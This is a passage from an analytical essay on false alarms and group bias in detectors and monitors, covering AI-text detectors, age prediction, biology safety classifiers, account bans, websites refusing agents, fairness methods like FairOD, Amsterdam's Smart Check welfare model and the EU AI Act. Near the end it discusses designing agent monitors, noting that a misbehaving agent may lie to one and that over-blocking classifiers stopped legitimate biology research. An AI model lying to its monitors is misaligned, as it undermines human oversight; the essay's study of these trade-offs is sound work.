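The edited versions show the effect of style more clearly, because the content and the author stay the same. Editing cut the false positive rate of a detector called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. More polished English can therefore make a writer look more or less like a machine, depending on the detector. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, which sells editing services, though the mixed results don't clearly favour its business.

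The direction of the bias can also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. A detector that flags predictable text would therefore tend to favour the non-native writers. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied to the 2023 study that it had found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum.

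Autistic writers may have a similar problem, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the existing evidence as anecdotal. It also points out that a plagiarism detector can show the passage someone copied, whereas an AI detector can't provide such evidence.

These detectors show that a classifier can mistake a group's style for evidence, but none of them monitors agents, so they cannot show how often an agent monitor makes that mistake.

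### Guessing a user's age from behaviour

ChatGPT's age check, which OpenAI announced in January 2026 in *Our approach to age prediction*, is closer to account monitoring. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If it flags an adult as a possible teenager, it can place extra restrictions on the account, even if the user has given a date of birth.

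Adults with unusual habits are the most likely to be misjudged. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults placed in the teenage version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage interests may be the cause. A nurse on night shifts or a teacher planning lessons could fit that description. However, the evidence consists of complaints and guesses about their causes, and nobody has shown that nurses or teachers are misjudged more often.

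OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. An adult can reverse the decision by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to an outside company called Persona. OpenAI then stops predicting the person's age. For most people this is a small, one-off nuisance that may be justified to protect children. It is a bigger problem for people who lack an accepted document or have good reason not to send a picture of their face.

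### Researchers and programmers

Some false alarms follow from a person's job, and a company may accept them deliberately. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, so it used a classifier to block almost all biology questions and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company expected many false alarms, but that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

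In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, and said the new version still generally caught harmful and risky requests. If so, at least about 85% of the earlier diversions were unnecessary by its own later standard, and the original classifier's precision was at most about 15%. Low precision can still be reasonable when a missed case might be catastrophic, but biologists bore the burden of the false alarms, and professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked in August.

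This differs from a baseline of typical behaviour because the company wrote down which topics to block. But unusual form can also trigger a filter. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that encoded text, long and complicated instructions, and the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program can resemble attempts to hide something. These are routine in programming but rare in everyday conversation. The warning is good evidence that the problem exists in a deployed system, though it doesn't include a rate.

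Researchers can sometimes get the restrictions eased, depending on what they can document. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and limits access to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

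On OpenAI's forum, a user named csernab complained that the company's coding agent, Codex, had started blocking routine biology work, such as debugging code and summarising results. The user believed that trusted access was available only in the United States, or was at least hard for individuals to get. In another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher wrote that small laboratories often rely on personal accounts and cannot get the enterprise version. These are only a few complaints, and other users may have had no difficulty. Still, they fit the published requirements, which a university department can meet much more easily than someone working alone.

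### Closed accounts

A company can also ban an account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 for every 100 appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 for every 100 appeals.

The higher success rate could mean that the company made more mistakes, that its reviewers became better at finding them, or that more people with good cases appealed. The false positive rate is unknown in both periods. The appeals received in 2026 equal 3.5% of the bans. Many of the other banned accounts may have belonged to spammers, and some to honest people who gave up.

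The totals cover all kinds of use, not just agents, and Anthropic does not break them down by language, country or disability. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account in an unsupported location as one reason the company may ban it. This is a written restriction on where the service is available, so such a ban is a false alarm only if the company has the location wrong.

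### Shops and websites that turn agents away

An agent also has to get past the defences of the websites it visits. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular sites with the same software and changed only the name it gave. When it identified itself as ChatGPT's agent, 21% of the sites refused it, compared with 5.7% for an unknown research bot and 0.5% for the Firefox browser.

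These sites were reacting to the agent's name, not to unusual behaviour, so the results are not evidence about anomaly detection. They do show that an agent can be refused for identifying itself honestly. From the researchers' campus network, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same software claimed to be an ordinary browser. The rules are also largely unpublished, since 88% of the refusals of agents working for a user came from sites whose published instructions for automated visitors did not exclude them.

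Chen and colleagues had AI models answer questions using what an agent received from 38 pages that refused it. The answers differed materially from those based on the normal page far more often than answers from two ordinary visits differed from each other. The gap was 83 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. A user who sees only the answer may not know that the agent never reached the page.

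The large developers' own agents have much less trouble. Anthropic's real agent, which sends requests from addresses the company publishes, received 77% of 180 pages that sites had blocked the researchers' imitation of it from reaching. The sites blocked the real agent from only 2%, and most of the other failures occurred because the agent declined to fetch the page. False alarms therefore mainly affect people who use agents from small companies or open-source projects, which cannot easily prove their identity.

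In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tried to open the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the page at 18.9% of the sites. The failure rate was 29% for retailers, 43% for the 35 travel companies and 8% for sports and venue sites. The researchers did not establish the causes, which included technical failures as well as refusals.

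They also examined four large merchants in more detail. Three turned the declared programs away, but all three let through an AI assistant running in a person's own browser, with the person present and approving each step. That is reassuring for people who can supervise an agent, but less useful to those who rely on one because they find the website difficult or impossible to operate.

PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* argues that if a bank refuses an agent's purchase because the pattern looks unusual, the customer may never see a checkout page or learn why the purchase was refused. The prediction is reasonable, since agents may shop at odd hours and across many merchants, but the article doesn't measure how often this happens.

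Disabled people already face a similar problem even when no AI agent is involved. Many websites use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, and some CAPTCHAs judge visitors by signs such as mouse movements. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), published on the Luxembourg government's site accessibilite.public.lu, warns that such checks can fail disabled people if the designers' idea of a "normal" user excludes them. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, are usually operated by keyboard, so there may be no mouse movements. In a survey of screen-reader users by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, CAPTCHA was by far the most problematic barrier. The survey covers all kinds of CAPTCHA, including visual puzzles, so it does not show how often behavioural checks mistake a blind person for a bot.

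## Ways to reduce the bias and what each costs

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it lets more misconduct through and can worsen the ratio of false alarm rates between groups. To narrow the gap between groups, an agency or AI company has to change how the detector scores people or how staff choose whom to check.

### A detector trained to flag groups equally

During training, an ordinary autoencoder minimises only its reconstruction error. FairOD, the version that Shekhar and colleagues designed to even out flag rates, minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

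*L* = *α* × *L*₁ + (1 − *α*) × *L*₂ + *γ* × *L*₃.

- *L*₁ is the reconstruction error.
- *L*₂ is the size of the correlation between people's anomaly scores and their group membership. With two groups, it is zero when both have the same average score.
- *L*₃ measures how far the ranking within each group departs from an ordinary autoencoder's ranking. Changes near the top count most, because those are the people an agency would investigate.

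The ranking term is meant to stop a detector from equalising flag rates by flagging real outliers in one group and random people in the other. When the researchers removed it, flag rates stayed about as equal on most datasets, but the rankings within groups got worse. FairOD needs people's group membership only during training, so an agency can score a new case without it.

FairOD brought flag rates close to equal on the same six datasets where the plain autoencoder had flagged minorities more often. It ranked true outliers about as well as the plain version, and sometimes slightly better. But the test was favourable to FairOD because outliers were about equally common in both groups, which made equal flag rates the right answer anyway.

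Equal average scores do not guarantee equal flag rates either, because a more varied group still has more extreme scores, as in the shop example. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is no guarantee, although it worked well in their tests.

FairOD also remained fragile when Ding and colleagues obscured people's group membership by altering the proxies for it. It can only even out treatment across the groups it has on record, so it may protect people less if they hide their background.

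An agency that cannot retrain its detectors could adjust their scores afterwards. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble*, combine the scores of several ordinary detectors and choose the weights that minimise

(distance from the original combined scores) + *α* × (gap between the groups' average scores).

A larger *α* makes the averages more equal but moves the scores further from their original values. The method has the same weakness as FairOD's parity term. The researchers also had to invent the groups for at least two of the eight test datasets.

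### Why flagged cases make poor records

Shekhar and colleagues also prove that if a detector flags every group at the same rate and is more precise than random checks, whose precision equals the overall base rate, it must overstate the base rate of at least one group.

Let *w* be group A's share of the population. Equal flag rates mean that group A also makes up a share *w* of the flagged cases. If *q* stands for a group's precision and *b* for its base rate, a useful detector must satisfy

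*w* *q*_A + (1 − *w*) *q*_B > *w* *b*_A + (1 − *w*) *b*_B.

This is possible only if *q* is larger than *b* in at least one group. Violators are then more common among that group's flagged members than in the group as a whole.

Without equal flag rates, a detector could beat random checks simply by flagging random members of the group with the higher base rate. Its precision would equal that group's base rate.

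The proof shows that equal flag rates do not solve the problem of selective labels, because the flagged cases are still a poor record of how often people break the rules. It is a weak objection to equal flag rates themselves, because nobody wants a detector whose flags are no better than chance within each group.

### Removing traits and proxies

Deleting a sensitive column is easy but often does little to reduce bias, as the payment-fraud audit found for the sex column. Deleting proxies as well can remove real evidence, such as a pensioner's house abroad, and the bias may still remain, as Rotterdam found.

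A more thorough method alters the data until a person's group is hard to predict from what remains. Shekhar and colleagues compared FairOD with three methods of this kind and a fourth that weights the groups differently. On average, FairOD came much closer than any of them to equal flag rates. The researchers argue that such methods lose accuracy unnecessarily because they change the data without regard to what the detector is meant to find. FairOD is their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

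### Separate baselines

Giving each group its own baseline removed the disparity in the shop example. An agency could get a similar result by ranking each group separately and flagging the same share of each list. This makes flag rates exactly equal without changing the rankings.

Shekhar and colleagues reject this simple solution because it uses a person's group to make the decision, which they say is unlawful in many settings, such as employment. The solution also requires the agency to hold sensitive data on everyone it scores.

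A small group's baseline will also be unreliable. Suppose an agency flags anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which should be about 0.6% of honest people. If it estimates the average and standard deviation from only 50 people, sampling error could easily make the share it actually flags anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%.

Separate baselines can also hide real violations. If half the groceries in a neighbourhood sold food on credit to food-stamp customers, as P&L Deli did, a baseline built from those groceries would make the practice look normal even though the rules forbid it. Separate baselines are therefore safer for habits that break no rule, such as charging round prices.

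For AI agents, a company can build a baseline for each task instead of each group of users, so it needs no sensitive data. Coding agents would be compared only with other coding agents. But misconduct that is common among coding agents, like the message boards at OpenAI, would still look normal.

### Random audits

Random checks give unbiased labels if investigators treat everyone alike, but they lead to more innocent people being investigated than targeted checks do. How many more depends on how common wrongdoing is and how accurate the targeting is.

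In Rotterdam, about 21% of random checks and probably 32% of the model's selections found a violation, so replacing the model with random checks would have meant checking roughly 110 more innocent people in every 1,000 checks. That is a modest increase in exchange for knowing which groups really break the rules. The tradeoff is worse when violations are rare. If only 2% of people were violators and 20% of the model's selections found one, 1,000 random checks would catch 20 violators instead of 200.

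An agency can make only some of its checks random. To estimate a base rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, it needs around 750 random checks in each group, about 735 of them on innocent people. It can also give everyone a known chance of being checked, with a higher chance for people with high scores, and weight the results to correct for the difference. If investigators check one in 100 low-scoring people, each of those results counts 100 times. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single violation by a low-scoring person can change it a lot.

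No published trial appears to have measured how much a fraud model's disparities shrink when random audits supply its labels.

Checking everyone would avoid the problem of selection. Until 2007, Amsterdam came close to this with a policy of visiting every welfare applicant at home, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The policy treated groups equally, but it intruded on every applicant.

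### Amsterdam's "Smart Check"

Amsterdam later made one of the most careful attempts to build a fair welfare-fraud model. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it with the city's cooperation. The city would not release individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

Smart Check scored new welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to investigators. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and they consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. They dropped some inputs after the council objected, but the council still wanted the project stopped. It argued that using an algorithm was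 disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city then compared how often the model wrongly flagged different groups. Its chosen measure was the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, which differs from the false positive rate because the denominator includes violators. The original model had these results:

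| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city measured wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in each group. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants counted as innocent, the non-Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The city's ratio is lower because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as innocent and so could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so some of this difference may itself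 be bias.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that violations by people with Western nationalities counted for more and those by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less. It did the reverse for applications with nothing to investigate. When the city tested the new model on earlier applications, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. It then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023.

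| Who or what selected the cases | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, especially non-Western | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The pilot reversed the original bias, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Some of this gap may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of men, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike.

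The model also did not achieve its main purpose, which was to reduce investigations and find more errors in each. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but it might not have fixed the new bias.

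Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality also widened that gap. Perfect equality on every measure is impossible when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that, in such cases, reducing bias on one measure will inevitably increase it on another.

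In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm. The project's manager had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, on a system it had expected to save €2.4 million a year.

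Stopping the model was reasonable, since it was no better than the caseworkers and the city could not show that it was fair. But the decision returned the work to caseworkers the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city's public record of the model, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, still lists more equal treatment as an advantage, although it marks the model as out of use.

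Smart Check shows that a correction can work on old applications and fail on new ones. An agency will discover such a failure only if it keeps measuring. Smart Check is one model tested on a fairly small number of people, so it does not prove that every such model will fail.

### What could help AI agents

No published study appears to have tested whether the following remedies reduce false alarms about unusual but legitimate work by AI agents.

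| Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Check authorisation and outcomes instead of familiarity | Identifying the remote service separated AI agents from their behavioural twins |
| Ask for an explanation before blocking | None found |
| Include varied legitimate runs in the baseline | Tests of monitors on routine runs only |
| Publish false positive rates by type of user | Private measurements of LinkedIn's ranking systems |

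An authorisation monitor would check whether the baker in Addis Ababa had approved a payment, not whether four in the morning is a normal time to make one. The operator would have to record permissions, including exceptions, in a form the monitor can read. Where the policy is ambiguous, as in the airline case, somebody has to decide what it means. Checking outcomes helps only when the result is hard to fake, which it was not in OpenAI's hacking exercises.

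If the monitor asks for an explanation first, honest users can clear up a misunderstanding before they lose anything. A misbehaving agent may lie, though, so its answer should count only if the monitor can check it. Asking the user instead is safer, but with a guard as error-prone as TS-Guard, about half of harmless ten-step tasks would stop for at least one question. Users asked that often may get tired and start approving everything. It would make sense to ask first about actions that are hard to undo and have a reviewer look at the rest later.

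With more varied runs, the monitor's data would include honest agents that work in different languages and serve people with different needs. But pooling all the runs could produce a baseline so broad that misconduct counts as normal, as happened in the shop example when the groups were equally large. It would be better for the monitor to learn several distinct patterns. People would also have to check that the new runs were legitimate.

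Publishing false positive rates should be easier for AI companies than for welfare agencies. When misconduct is very rare, nearly all runs are innocent, so the rate is close to the number of false flags divided by the number of runs. A company that reviews its flags carefully could estimate it without auditing many of the runs that passed. It could start by publishing a rate for each language, because its records already include language but usually not race or disability.

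### Measuring disparities without exposing anyone's group

LinkedIn has built a way to measure racial disparities without assigning a race to any individual. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have disclosed their race or ethnicity. The company therefore divides the work between two teams.

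1. A testing team uses surnames, locations and census tables to estimate the probability that each member belongs to each of six groups. It also uses the voluntary answers, after changing about one in 19 of them at random so that nobody can be sure what a particular person said.
2. The product team holds the AI system's results. Each team encrypts the members' identities with its own key, and the order of encryption makes no difference. The teams can therefore match their records without revealing who is in them.
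3. The product team encrypts the results in a form that the testing team can add up but not read.
4. The testing team calculates a total for each group, and the product team decrypts only the totals. The teams delete the individual data.

Applied to a monitor, the estimated false positive rate for group *g* would be

(Σ *p*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ) / (Σ *p*ᵢ),

where the sums cover innocent users, *p*ᵢ is the probability that user *i* belongs to *g*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the monitor flagged that user and 0 otherwise.

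The weighting can hide a disparity. Suppose every user has a 50% chance of belonging to group A and a 50% chance of belonging to group B, and the true false positive rates are 2% and 10%. The formula gives 6% for both. Real surnames and locations are more informative, but the estimate will still tend to understate the gap if the monitor reacts to another difference between the groups, such as dialect. Osoba and colleagues list bias in such estimates as a known limitation.

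LinkedIn has used the method on two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disadvantage for any group. For the system that recommends items, it looked for groups whose confidence intervals did not overlap, a lenient test because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. LinkedIn also left members in some US states out of the measurements because of local privacy laws.

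This shows that a large company can do the calculation, but nobody has published results from using it on fraud flags or agent monitors. Surnames also reveal little about disability, so a company would need volunteers or test accounts to measure bias related to disability.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Credit scoring is also high-risk, but financial fraud detection is an exception, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes. A bank may therefore face these duties when it predicts whether an applicant will repay, but not when it screens the same applicant for fraud. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply to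 its fraud screening.

The Act is less clear about models that only select benefit cases for investigation. Guidance from the European Commission excludes tools that only recommend who should assess an application, and an agency might describe a model like Smart Check as such a tool. But a recital, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to systems for determining whether people are legitimately entitled to their benefits, which sounds much more like fraud control.

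None of the high-risk duties applies to these systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then, such as an old private credit-scoring model, are covered only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, such as an old welfare model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

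The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring already applies, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the official guidelines allow fraud detection and credit scoring that have a clearly defined purpose and comply with other law. This weakens Amnesty International's case for calling the Danish benefit controls social scoring, unless those controls break another law.

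The July regulation also now lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, which include fraud models that learn from the cases they selected.

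For most systems, the amendment gives only a permission and creates no duty to test for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Developers of high-risk systems will have that duty under the Act's data rules from December 2027. The provisions on benefits and credit do not cover a monitor that stops an AI agent, but if a company used the monitor to evaluate the employee behind the agent, the monitor could fall under the separate high-risk category for monitoring workers.
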